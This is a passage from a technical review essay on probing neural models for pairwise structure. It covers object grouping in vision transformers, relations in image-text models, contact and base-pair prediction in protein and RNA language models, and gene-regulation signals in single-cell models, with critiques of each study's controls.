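For two patches of one object at distance $d$, the probability that the probe joins them follows the curve

$$P(d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

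The curve starts near $a + c$, falls over a typical distance $\lambda$ and levels off at $c$. On COCO, a second set of photographs, DINOv3's probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, with $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$. Accuracy on same-object pairs in ADE20K fell from 97.5% for objects of 2–4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. Distance seems to explain most of this drop in accuracy, because the curve was nearly the same for objects of different sizes.

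Singal found the decay with three kinds of probe and attributes it to the model's representations. One of these probes, which Singal calls linear, has the score $w \cdot (x \odot y) + b$ and is the same as Li and colleagues' diagonal bilinear probe. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so it can detect sameness, whereas the probe that Li and colleagues call linear only adds. This is partly why "linear" probes do well in Singal's study and badly in Li and colleagues' study.

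The three probes may agree because of their training, since they all learned from pairs in which nearby patches were more likely to share an object. A probe that can extract position from the vectors should therefore give uncertain pairs lower scores the farther apart the patches are, just as a structural probe can learn that linked words tend to be neighbours. Training on same-object and different-object pairs matched for distance would test this.

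The floor of 0.44 is also hard to interpret, because the study doesn't report how often the probe joins equally distant patches of *different* objects. The value is below one half, so the probe no longer favours "same" at that distance, although Singal takes it as evidence that distant patches remain connected.

A more telling result concerns two objects of one class. The probe joined patches from two different chairs, say, more often than patches from a chair and a table. At the layer where the effect was largest, the gap was 13.5 percentage points for DINOv2 and 12.5 for DINOv3. Chairs often stand next to each other, so some of the gap could be due to distance. Singal removed this factor by matching, which works as in this invented example:

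| | Same class: wrongly joined | Different class: wrongly joined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near pairs | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Far pairs | 15% | 5% | 10 |
| All pairs, if 80% of same-class pairs but only 20% of different-class pairs are near | 35% | 10% | 25 |

The raw gap of 25 points is mostly an effect of distance. Computing the gap separately for near and far pairs and then averaging gives the correct figure of 10. In the real data, matching hardly changed the gap, which was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on object size. Plain cosine similarity between the vectors gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points, so the trained probe relied on class more than similarity alone would explain. It may have learned to do so because two different objects in a photograph usually belong to different classes.

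At the other three depths tested, the gap was 4 to 7 points, and in DINOv2 it was smallest at the last layer. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' account that late layers merge objects of the same class. Their evidence came from a few artificial images, so Singal's result deserves more weight for ordinary photographs.

Matching objects by size did nearly eliminate another apparent effect, in which partly hidden objects held together 8–10 points better than fully visible ones. Singal attributes this effect to partly hidden objects tending to be larger, but that can't be the whole explanation, because larger objects scored worse.

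The probe also joined a part to its whole, such as a handle to its mug, as readily as it joined two patches of the mug. This is correct if the whole mug counts as one object, but not if the handle counts as a separate one. Whether two patches belong to the same object therefore depends on the chosen scale, much as semantic roles depend on the labelling scheme.

### Telling two zebras apart

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, made the test harder and trained no probe. They compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, matching the distance and direction between patches exactly. Neither category nor proximity could then distinguish the two kinds of pair. They report the AUC, the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Before matching, proximity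 alone reached an AUC of 0.79 on same-category pairs.

Cosine similarity between the patches' ordinary vectors reached only 0.55–0.63 across eight models. Comparisons inside selected attention heads did better, with the best for each model between 0.62 and 0.81. An attention head turns each patch's vector into a query and a key, and sets attention by the product of one patch's query and another's key:

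$$q_i \cdot k_j = h_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, h_j$$

This has the same bilinear form as Li and colleagues' probe, but the weights come from the model's own training rather than from object labels. The researchers did use labels to choose the heads, which they then tested on other images. MAE tied with DINOv3 for the highest score, which is further evidence against the claim that MAE barely represents objects.

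In these heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region, which Sabri and colleagues call the object's address. Comparing addresses gave an AUC of 0.94 for different body parts of the same person, against 0.65 for comparing ordinary vectors. Exact copies of a zebra pasted into one picture had separate addresses, even at layer 10 of 12. A query depends linearly on the patch's normalised vector, so a bilinear probe could in principle have made a similar comparison. Li and colleagues' probe may have merged the identical cars because it was trained on ordinary photographs, where exact copies are rare.

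Sabri and colleagues also intervened on one head in DINOv2. In the query for a patch on person A, they changed the region-selecting part to match that of a patch on person B. The head's attention moved from A towards B, whereas an equally large change in random directions left it mostly on A. This is better evidence of use than the shuffling experiment because it includes the right control and tests a specific prediction. However, the effect was limited to that head, and attention in later heads still favoured A. The experiment therefore shows how the query directs one head's attention, but not that the model came to treat the patch as part of B.

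Other heads seem to help by following outlines. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained Li and colleagues' bilinear probe on images of two identical coloured blobs, then tested it on images whose patches they had rotated or swapped, which broke the outlines but kept the colours. Accuracy usually fell but stayed far above the baseline of 50.1%, so continuous outlines are one cue among several. Part of the drop might come from testing the probe on an unfamiliar kind of image.

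Tartaglini and Lepori then found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when an outline continues across the border between them. Disabling the five most sensitive heads often lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Because the outcome measured was the probe's accuracy, this result helps to explain how the signal arises but doesn't show what the model does with it.

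### Grouping patches and binding features

An image of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. The two differ only in which colour goes with which shape, and a correct grouping of patches doesn't by itself specify this. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that vision transformers may encode which patches belong together without encoding which features belong together. The group, which includes three of the four researchers behind the same-object probe, criticises that probe for assuming that each patch shows a single, well-isolated object.

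Their alternative has no pairs of patches. Let $F$ list which features are present in the image, and let $O$ list which objects are present, where each object is a combination of features. The binding information in a representation $Z$ is $I(O;Z)$, the number of bits $Z$ gives about the list of objects. Some of those bits only concern which features are present. Since $O$ determines $F$, subtraction removes them:

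$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

In the main experiment, each image contained 18 coloured shapes out of 64 possible combinations. The list of objects had an uncertainty of 39.9 bits, and the list of features had one of 7.0 bits. Huang and colleagues first probed DINOv2-Large's single summary vector for the whole image, then its full set of patch vectors.

| Vectors and probe | Bits about objects | Share of 39.9 bits | Share beyond features |
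|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary, bilinear | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary, deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches, attention and bilinear | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe found almost nothing beyond the list of features. This failure is more informative than an additive pairwise probe's failure because the summary is one vector. The model could have given "red square" its own direction in that vector's space, and a linear probe would have found that direction. Apparently the model stores most of what the other probes found as combinations of colour and shape.

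Huang and colleagues' best probe recovered less than half of the binding information from the summary vector. They conclude that the vector encodes less than half, but by Pimentel and colleagues' argument, an ideal probe might recover far more.

The high score for the patch vectors is less impressive because the shapes did not overlap. The vector for a patch on a red square can therefore encode both "red" and "square" without any link to other patches. The attention probe only has to find that patch, and Huang and colleagues report that it nearly always did. Grouping patches may therefore be unnecessary for binding features, as well as insufficient.

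The two measures also rank models differently. DINOv2-Large did much better than CLIP on the same-object task. But when the summary vector was joined with the average patch vector, CLIP scored higher for binding information beyond features on three of four datasets, for example 47.7% against 41.8% on coloured shapes.

### Relations between labelled regions

Before researchers probed patches for objects, they probed image-text models whose input was already divided into objects. For these models, from around 2020, a separate object detector found regions containing, for example, a man or a horse, and supplied a vector for each region. The model processed these vectors together with the words of a caption. Researchers could therefore start by probing pairs of regions as they had probed pairs of words.

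*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) tested two such models, UNITER and LXMERT, on identifying whether two regions are related and on naming the relation, such as "wearing" or "holds". These tasks correspond to arc prediction and arc classification. The probe applies one matrix to the first region's vector and another to the second's, multiplies the results entry by entry, and adds up the products with learned weights. The probe is therefore bilinear, and because the two matrices differ, it can represent relations that run one way.

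The study's most useful comparison paired each image with a caption for something else. The table gives the best layer's accuracy at naming relations with the right caption, and the range of accuracies over the same part of the network with the wrong caption. Guessing would give about 3%.

| Source of the region vectors | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 36.4 | 36.4 |
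| UNITER | 56.6 | 36.7–37.7 |
| LXMERT, after text and image meet | 69.7 | 11.9–13.2 |

UNITER's advantage over the detector almost disappeared with the wrong caption, so most of its improvement must have come from the text. If the caption says that a man is wearing a hat, the model can copy "wearing" into the vectors for the man and the hat without recognising the relation in the picture. It still has to find the right regions, which is a useful but different ability. Cao, Gan and colleagues conclude that both models inherently register visual relations, but their comparison undermines that conclusion.

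LXMERT's result is more extreme. Its first five layers process the image alone, and in those layers the probe did no better than with the detector's vectors. Accuracy then jumped to 68% in the first layer that mixes in the text, but with the wrong caption it fell far below the detector's level, so the text seems to have overwritten information from the image. On the question of *whether* two regions were related, the probe scored 85–87% with either caption, compared with 77% for the detector, so that improvement didn't depend on the caption describing the image. The study doesn't explain it.

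Milewski, de Lhoneux and Moens (2022), in *Finding Structural Knowledge in Multimodal-BERT*, went further and applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe directly to image regions. This required a tree, which an image doesn't have, so they derived one from the caption and called it a scene tree. Take *a man in a red hat rides a horse*:

1. The phrases *a man*, *a red hat* and *a horse* each match a region, and the whole image serves as the root.
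2. Above *hat* in the sentence's dependency tree, the nearest word that belongs to another phrase is *man*, so the hat's region attaches to the man's.
3. Above *man* and *horse* there is only the verb *rides*, which has no region, so both attach to the whole image.

In this scene tree, the hat is one link from the man and three from the horse. The probe predicted these distances from the region vectors of UNITER and ViLBERT, a similar model. Its predictions got worse from layer to layer and were much less accurate than predictions from the detector's original vectors. A second probe, for depth in the tree, did only slightly better than the baselines. Milewski and colleagues conclude that these models do not encode scene trees.

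The conclusion is fair for distances that a structural probe can read, but the failure may be due more to the trees than to the models. Each photograph in the dataset has about five captions, and different captions can give it different scene trees. If another caption read *a red hat sits on a man's head*, the hat would no longer attach to the man. The detector's success also suggests that object types predict much of the tree, since hats usually attach to people. The structural probe worked on sentences because language constrains the grammatical relations between words. Nothing comparable makes a hat one link from a man in a photograph, so there was little reason for the models to learn that distance.

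## Proteins and RNA: which positions touch or pair

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common. The chain folds into a compact shape, so two amino acids a hundred positions apart can end up touching. RNA is a chain of four kinds of bases, A, C, G and U. It folds too, largely because A can bond with U, and G with C or U. Most language models for proteins and RNA treat each amino acid or base as one unit and learn to fill in missing ones from the rest of the sequence, as BERT does with words. Their training data usually includes sequences but not folded shapes.

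A contact map is a table that shows which pairs of positions in a protein touch. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) defines two amino acids as in contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other but at least six positions apart in the chain. The contact labels come from laboratory measurements of folded proteins, so they don't depend on a linguistic theory or on how someone worded a caption.

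### Strong attention falls on contacts

An attention weight already belongs to a pair of positions, so an experimenter can compare it with the contact map without training a probe. Vig and colleagues did this for every attention head in five protein transformers. The weights from one position add up to 1, and they counted a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ above 0.3 as strong. Each head's score is the share of its strong weights that connect touching positions:

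$$\frac{\text{number of contacts with } \alpha_{ij} > 0.3}{\text{number of pairs with } \alpha_{ij} > 0.3}$$

The best head scored between 44.5% and 63.2%, depending on the model, although only 1.3% of all pairs in the data are contacts. The heads most aligned with contacts were in the deepest layers. ProtBert-BFD had the top score. It is the same size as ProtBert, which scored 58.5%, but was trained on about ten times as many sequences.

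The best of several hundred heads can score well by chance, so Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads. They also tried two null models, a network with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced any strong attention weights to score. They therefore kept the trained models and randomly shuffled the attention weights that each position gave to the others.

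This null model shows that the strong weights don't land on contacts by chance, but it doesn't control for distance along the chain. If contacts are more common at some distances than at others, a head that always attends a fixed number of positions ahead could score above 1.3% without any information about folding. Moving each strong weight to another pair the same distance apart would be a better test. Distance could explain part of the 63% score, but probably not all of it. The score also ignores missed contacts, so a head can score high with a few hundred strong weights that cover only a small share of the contacts.

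### A contact map from 20 proteins

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, combined the heads with a small trained probe. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 33 layers of 20 heads, so each protein yields 660 attention maps. The method has three steps:

1. Make each map symmetric. Attention from position $i$ to $j$ usually differs from attention from $j$ to $i$, but contact has no direction.
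2. Correct for the background, because some positions receive strong attention from almost everywhere.
3. Give each head a weight and add up the weighted maps. A logistic regression learns the weights and turns the sum into a probability of contact. A penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and 102 heads kept a nonzero one.

The background correction in the second step is

$$F^{\text{corrected}}_{ij} = F_{ij} - \frac{F_i\, F_j}{F}$$

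where $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the totals for the two positions and $F$ is the total of the whole map. Suppose the totals are 2 and 3 and the whole map adds up to 60. The expected value for the pair is then $2 \times 3 / 60 = 0.1$, so a raw value of 0.1 becomes 0 and a raw value of 0.5 becomes 0.4. Like an additive baseline, the correction accounts for what each position explains by itself.

Rao and colleagues trained the regression on 20 proteins and tested it on 14,842. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L$ highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart and reported the percentage that were true contacts. A protein of 100 amino acids has 2,926 such pairs, few of which touch. The table also gives the percentage for only the top $L/2$ and $L/5$ pairs. Gremlin, an established program, predicts contacts from a set of related proteins without a language model.

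| Source of the prediction | Top $L$ | Top $L/2$ | Top $L/5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, same sequences as ESM-1b | 31.3 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
| Gremlin, larger sets of relatives | 39.3 | 52.2 | 62.8 |
| ESM-1, 6 layers | 13.2 | 16.7 | 21.5 |
| ESM-1, 34 layers | 34.7 | 44.6 | 56.0 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 34.1 | 45.0 | 57.4 |
| ESM-1b | 41.1 | 53.3 | 66.1 |

If the regression could find contacts by itself, the six-layer model would have done better. Three further tests suggest that the language model learned the contacts. ESM-1b's best single head, used without a regression, scored 29.3 on the top $L$. A regression trained on one protein averaged 35.6, although the result varied a lot with the choice of protein. When Rao and colleagues trained the regression on Gremlin's predictions instead of measured contacts, so that it never received a real structure, it still scored 39.9.

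Contact precision also rose steadily during training as the models got better at predicting hidden amino acids. But in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of 32 language models, probe scores hardly tracked grammatical accuracy. The two results aren't directly comparable, but contacts may matter more for the training task because an amino acid constrains the ones it touches.

Measured labels still depend on what the experimenter counts as a contact, so some of the probe's apparent errors may not be errors. Many false contacts were within a few positions of a true one, so a slightly different cut-off might have counted them as correct. In one protein that works as a pair of identical chains, the apparently false contacts were real contacts between the two chains.

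### Reading attention and reading representations

A probe on representations has to learn how to compare two vectors. A probe on attention maps only has to learn which heads are useful, because each head has already compared the vectors using weights from the model's own training. Rao and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on 15 hard proteins from a structure-prediction contest. Their probe on representations was bilinear and read the last layer.

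| Probe | Training proteins | Precision, top $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on attention | 20 | 18.6 |
| Bilinear, on representations | 20 | 11.2 |
| Bilinear, on representations | 14,257 | 20.1 |

With 20 proteins, the bilinear probe did worse than the single best attention head (13.6). With about 700 times as many, it slightly overtook the regression, though a lead of 1.5 points means little with only 15 test proteins. The representations therefore contain the contacts too, but extracting them takes far more examples. Much of this difference may be due to probe size, since the regression has 661 weights and the bilinear probe about 1.3 million. The regression also had access to all 33 layers.

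Vig and colleagues compared attention and representations layer by layer in TapeBert, a 12-layer model. The attention probe used all the heads in one layer. The representation probe was a linear classifier on the elementwise differences and products of the two positions' vectors. Information about contacts built up gradually in the representations over many layers, but appeared in attention only in the last one or two. Anyone who probed only attention would conclude that the model computes contacts only in its final layers, which seems to be wrong.

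Attention is still attractive as evidence because it shows that the model moves information between touching positions, but it doesn't show that this information affects the output. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as purely associative.

Some newer models have a third place to probe, a separate vector for every pair of positions. ESMFold, which predicts a protein's full 3D shape, keeps these pair vectors alongside the usual vector for each position. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) found that the pair vectors were 91% geometric, while the single-position vectors kept the information about the sequence. Finding geometry in ESMFold is much less surprising than finding a contact map in ESM-1b, because ESMFold learned from known structures.

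### Which positions mutate together

A model could find contacts without having learned anything about the physics of folding. Suppose two touching amino acids fit together, one large and one small. If a mutation makes the small one larger, the protein may stop working unless the large one shrinks. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call co-evolution. Gremlin finds such positions by fitting a Potts model to aligned sequences of related proteins. The model has a number for every combination of two positions and the amino acids at them. A language model trained on millions of sequences could have learned the same statistics.

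Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested this on ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They used a method with no probe and no labels, the categorical Jacobian. It changes the amino acid at position $i$ to each of the 20 possibilities in turn and records how the model's prediction changes at every other position. If $f_{j,b}$ is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, then

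$$J[i,a,j,b] = f_{j,b}(\text{sequence with } a \text{ at } i) - f_{j,b}(\text{original sequence})$$

Each pair of positions has 400 of these numbers. After centring and symmetrising, the square root of the sum of their squares measures how strongly the two positions depend on each other. The background correction above then turns this into the final contact score. The same procedure applied to a Potts model returns exactly the numbers that the Potts model stores, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly.

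On 1,431 proteins, 80% of ESM-2's top $L/2$ long-range pairs were true contacts, compared with 67% for a linear model of co-evolution and 87% for a trained contact predictor that takes ESM-2's attention as input. All these proteins have more than 1,000 known relatives, which helps every method. Larger versions of ESM-2 also matched the linear model's individual numbers more closely, up to a plateau.

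The Jacobian is better evidence than any probe score that a model uses contact information, because it measures how one position affects the model's output at another. Rao and colleagues reported an early result of the same kind. They used ESM-1b to repeatedly hide and refill parts of a protein, creating an artificial family of relatives, then ran Gremlin on that family. Gremlin found contacts with a precision of 14.5, so the sequences the model produced contained some of the contact information.

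Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 has not learned the physics of folding, because its accuracy depends heavily on how many relatives a protein has in the training data, which physics wouldn't explain. They also looked at 18 shortened versions of proteins, known as isoforms. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two helices, which should expose water-repelling amino acids and probably stop the protein folding properly. ESMFold still predicted almost the same shape as the matching part of the complete protein, and so did AlphaFold2, which takes a set of related proteins as input. These predictions are implausible, but they haven't been proven wrong because nobody has measured the isoforms' real shapes.

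That leaves two ways ESM-2 could store co-evolution. It might recognise the whole family a protein belongs to and recall that family's contacts, or it might recall contacts for pairs of short segments, whatever protein they occur in. To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid a whole protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids, then gradually revealed more. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contacts about three times as effectively as revealing random ones. For segments close together in the chain, 16 extra amino acids on each side were enough in half the cases.

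The contacts often appeared abruptly. In the protein SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices about 200 positions apart when given 13 extra amino acids on each side, but predicted a complete one when given 14. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 mostly looks up pairs of segments, although they acknowledge that a long enough segment might also identify the whole protein.

They support this with a storage estimate. Recording every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers, while recording only the contacts would take about 4 billion, close to the number of weights at which ESM-2 stops improving much. This is suggestive at best, since a network doesn't store one fact per weight.

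Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, changed activity inside the model to find which internal features cause its predictions. They combine the two accounts, concluding that short motifs control whether the model recognises a domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment of this kind on the smallest ESM-2 model. Weakening a single feature in layer 4 changed the geometry of the predicted contacts, and the change varied consistently with the amount of weakening.

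### What happens when the amino acids change names

Batra and Keluskar (2026) dispute the co-evolution account in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*. They renamed the 20 amino acids the same way in every sequence. Positions that varied together still do, and Batra and Keluskar prove that a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences gives the same contacts. The table shows the share of each language model's original top contacts that it still predicted after the renaming.

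| Model | All 20 renamed at random | Renamed within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |

With random renaming, ESM-2 kept no more contacts than expected by chance, and versions from 8 million to 3 billion parameters did about equally badly. The number of changed letters doesn't explain the loss. On the protein cytochrome c, renaming within groups changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%. This fits an earlier finding by Vig and colleagues that their models' heads tended to treat two amino acids alike if evolution often swaps one for the other. On protein G, however, renaming within groups also destroyed the contact map.

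Batra and Keluskar conclude that precise contact maps don't prove that a model computes contacts through co-evolution. This is right if computing through co-evolution means working out the statistics afresh from the input. But it doesn't count against the claim by Zhang and colleagues that ESM-2 looks up statistics it has *stored*. Stored statistics have to refer to actual amino acids, so a lookup should fail on a protein whose amino acids have been renamed.

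The comparison with the Potts model is also uneven, because Batra and Keluskar refitted the Potts model to the renamed sequences but did not retrain ESM-2. ESM-2's design treats all amino acids alike before training, so a copy trained from scratch on a renamed database should handle renamed proteins as well as the original handles real ones. Batra and Keluskar acknowledge that a retrained model might pass.

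Their result for MSA Transformer is more informative. Like Gremlin, this model receives a set of related proteins as input, so it could in principle have found the contacts from the renamed set alone, but it mostly did not.

Stored statistics should also work less well on unfamiliar proteins. Batra and Keluskar cite a 2026 paper by Rome Thorstenson in which contact precision fell by 30–36 points on a test set cleaned of overlap with the training data.

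### RNA pairs in unfamiliar families

The drop in performance on unfamiliar sequences is clearer for RNA. *Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction* (Zablocki, Bugnon and colleagues, 2024) trained the same probe on each of six frozen RNA language models to predict which bases pair. The plain-sequence baseline gave the probe only the letter at each position, encoded as four numbers.

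This probe is much larger than those of Rao and colleagues. It shrinks the vectors, joins them for every pair of positions, and passes the resulting grid through convolutional layers that also use neighbouring pairs. The plain-sequence baseline is essential because the probe can learn by itself that base pairs come in runs, where the next base on one side pairs with the previous base on the other. The table gives the median F1 on four tests of increasing difficulty.

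| Input or method | Random split | Similar sequences removed | New families | Measured 3D structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 0.57 | 0.35 | below 0.45 | below 0.40 |
| RNA-FM | 0.91 | 0.52 | below 0.45 | below 0.40 |
| RiNALMo | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.44 | below 0.40 |
| ERNIE-RNA | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.67 | below 0.40 |
| Energy-based program | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Specialised network, no language model | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

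A random split leaves close relatives of the training sequences in the test set, so high scores on it are weak evidence that a model can predict folding. The specialised network scored highest on that split without any pretraining on unlabelled sequences. On new families, only ERNIE-RNA matched the energy-based program, which predicts pairs from the physics of bonding. But ERNIE-RNA's attention has a built-in preference for A–U, G–C and G–U pairs, so its success isn't good evidence that a model learns pairing from filling in hidden bases.

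On the measured structures, no language model clearly beat the plain sequence. Zablocki and colleagues suggest that pretraining may miss important information, but the probe could equally explain this result. It had only 150 structures, including 30 for validation, and the bilinear protein probe also did badly with few examples.

They also removed each of nine RNA families from the probe's training data in turn. For transfer RNA, the probe scored 0.86 with RiNALMo and about 0.46 with the plain sequence. For 5S ribosomal RNA, it scored 0.82 and less than 0.26, respectively. Pretraining therefore made these pairs much easier to find. For telomerase RNA, which has the longest sequences, the probe scored below 0.15 with every language model.

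The probe was not trained on these families, but the language models may have been. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparative Review of RNA Language Models* that transfer and ribosomal RNA dominate the database used to train most RNA models. As with proteins, the high scores may partly reflect stored statistics about well-known families.

Fine-tuning, which also changes the language model's weights, doesn't remove the weakness. In *RiNALMo* (2024), Penić, Vlašić and colleagues held out each of nine families in turn and fine-tuned their model on the other eight. It averaged 0.72 on the held-out families and beat the energy-based program they compared it with on every one except telomerase, where it scored 0.12. These scores partly reflect the labelled structures used in fine-tuning, as well as the pretraining.

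### One attention head for RNA

Wang and colleagues used a single attention head from each of 13 RNA models instead of a large probe. For each model, they used 40 RNAs to choose a threshold and the head that best matched the base pairs, then tested that head on 70 other RNAs. They applied the same symmetrising and background correction as Rao and colleagues. As controls, they added three DNA models and ESM-2.

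The DNA models' attention contained no information about base pairs, and neither did that of RNA models trained on a single specialised type of RNA. So neither the transformer architecture nor training on just any genetic sequence is enough for attention to reflect base pairs. RNA-MSM, which was trained on sets of related RNAs, scored best. That fits the co-evolution account, since paired positions in RNA also tend to change together. If a G that pairs with a C mutates to A, a change from C to U restores the bond.

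Models that did well on base pairs often did poorly at recognising whether two RNAs belong to the same family. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of unbalanced training. One of their two main examples, MP-RNA, was trained with structure annotations, so its base-pair score is weak evidence of what a model learns from sequences alone.

Every RNA model scored lower than ESM-2 did on protein contacts, and the scores varied widely between RNAs. Wang and colleagues suggest that mutations that occur together are harder to recognise with RNA's four letters than with proteins' 20. They doubt that model size is the main reason, because ESM-2's F1 hardly changed between 8 million parameters (0.67) and 15 billion (0.64).

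That last argument is doubtful, because their definition of a protein contact sets no minimum distance along the chain. Neighbouring amino acids are always close together, so a head that attends to nearby positions could score well even in a tiny model. When *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counted only long-range contacts, the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 was consistently more precise than the 8-million-parameter version.

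## Genomics: which gene regulates which, and how species are related

Links between genes are harder to check than contacts between amino acids because the records of gene links are incomplete. Much of what researchers have found in models of gene activity and of DNA could also be explained by simple statistics that need no neural network and give similar results to the relations under study.

### Genes as units

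Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes but use, or *express*, different ones. To express a gene, a cell makes RNA copies of it, and single-cell sequencing counts these copies for each gene in each cell. Some genes code for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. A regulatory link runs from a transcription factor to its target gene and is labeled as activating or repressing, so it has a direction and a label, like a dependency link.

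Single-cell models treat a cell much as BERT treats a sentence, with genes in place of words. scGPT starts with a vector for each gene that combines its name and expression level. Geneformer, trained on about 30 million cells, receives a cell's genes ranked by expression. Both learn by filling in hidden parts of a cell's profile.

That task rewards learning *co-expression*, meaning which genes tend to be active in the same cells. Two genes can be co-expressed without either regulating the other, for example when one transcription factor switches on both. Co-expression is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish a regulator from its target.

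Labels usually come from databases such as TRRUST, which marks many of its links as activating or repressing, and DoRothEA, which grades links by confidence. Both contain only a fraction of the real links and overrepresent well-studied genes. Regulation also differs between cell types. A real link missing from the database becomes a negative example, so a correct prediction can count as an error.

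The bias towards well-studied genes can also inflate scores. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, measured how well co-expression in brain tissue predicts TRRUST's links. The AUC was 0.76 (chance is 0.5). It was still 0.69 after the links were randomly rewired so that each gene kept the same number of them. Most of the signal therefore came from which genes have many recorded links, much as a hypernymy probe can succeed by recognising common categories.

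### Do scores for pairs add anything?

Kendiukhov's main test replaces the databases with experiments that silence one gene at a time and record which other genes change. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the others by Geneformer's attention between them and the silenced gene, then checked whether the genes that changed ranked high. Those genes include indirect targets, so the test measures the effects of silencing a gene rather than its direct links.

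The table gives the AUC for K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a retinal cell line. Dropout is the share of cells in which sequencing detects no copies of a gene.

| Basis for the ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-expression with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Variance of the other gene's expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Mean expression, variance and dropout together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
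| Change from adding attention to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene's variance doesn't depend on which gene the experimenters silenced, so ranking by variance uses no information about the pair. It still easily outperforms attention, presumably because a gene whose expression varies a lot is more likely to change measurably after almost any disturbance.

A classifier that receives these features might also memorise which genes often respond. Kendiukhov therefore repeated the comparison in three ways, excluding the test pairs' silenced genes, responding genes, or both from training. Neither logistic regression nor boosted decision trees gained much from the pairwise scores. The largest gain was 0.009 in the area under the precision–recall curve, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

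The test may favour single-gene features, because a gene counts as changed only if its expression shifts by a minimum amount. To control for this, Kendiukhov compared each changed gene with unchanged genes of similar mean expression, variance and dropout. Attention's AUC fell to 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1, and adding it to the single-gene features still did not improve prediction. Perfect matching would have made those features useless, and any signal left in attention would then have been new information, so the matching probably left some differences between the groups.

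These results are a good reason not to infer regulatory networks from attention weights. They are weaker evidence that the models encode nothing about regulation, because Kendiukhov didn't train a bilinear probe on the two genes' vectors, and such a probe might find links that don't appear in the attention weights.

### Removing the supposed regulatory heads

Geneformer has 324 attention heads. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well their attention matched TRRUST, switched off the best ones and repeated the test on K562:

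| Heads switched off | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Best 5 | 0.704 |
| Best 10 | 0.704 |
| Best 20 | 0.703 |
| Best 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 at random | 0.697 |

Only the drop from removing random heads was statistically significant. Removing the best-matching heads did change the model's output, by 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads do not causally contribute to predicting what happens when a gene is silenced.

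The experiment's design may explain much of this. The baseline of 0.704 is the AUC for attention in layer 13. If the experiment always took its scores from that layer, changes to later layers couldn't affect them. That would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 or disabling the feed-forward part of layer 15 left the AUC at exactly 0.704. The heads that match TRRUST best tend to be in late layers, whereas random heads come from the whole network, so removing random heads would lower the AUC more.

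The experiment also computed its outcome score from attention rather than from Geneformer's prediction for a cell with a silenced gene. It therefore can't show whether the model uses these heads to make such predictions.

### Does attention track co-expression?

Kendiukhov concludes that attention reflects co-expression and not regulation. The K562 results are consistent with this, with AUCs of 0.704 for attention and 0.703 for co-expression. But two rankings can have the same AUC and disagree about individual pairs. On other data, the scores also differ. Attention did better than co-expression on RPE1 and worse, at 0.55 against 0.65, in K562 experiments that activated genes instead of silencing them.

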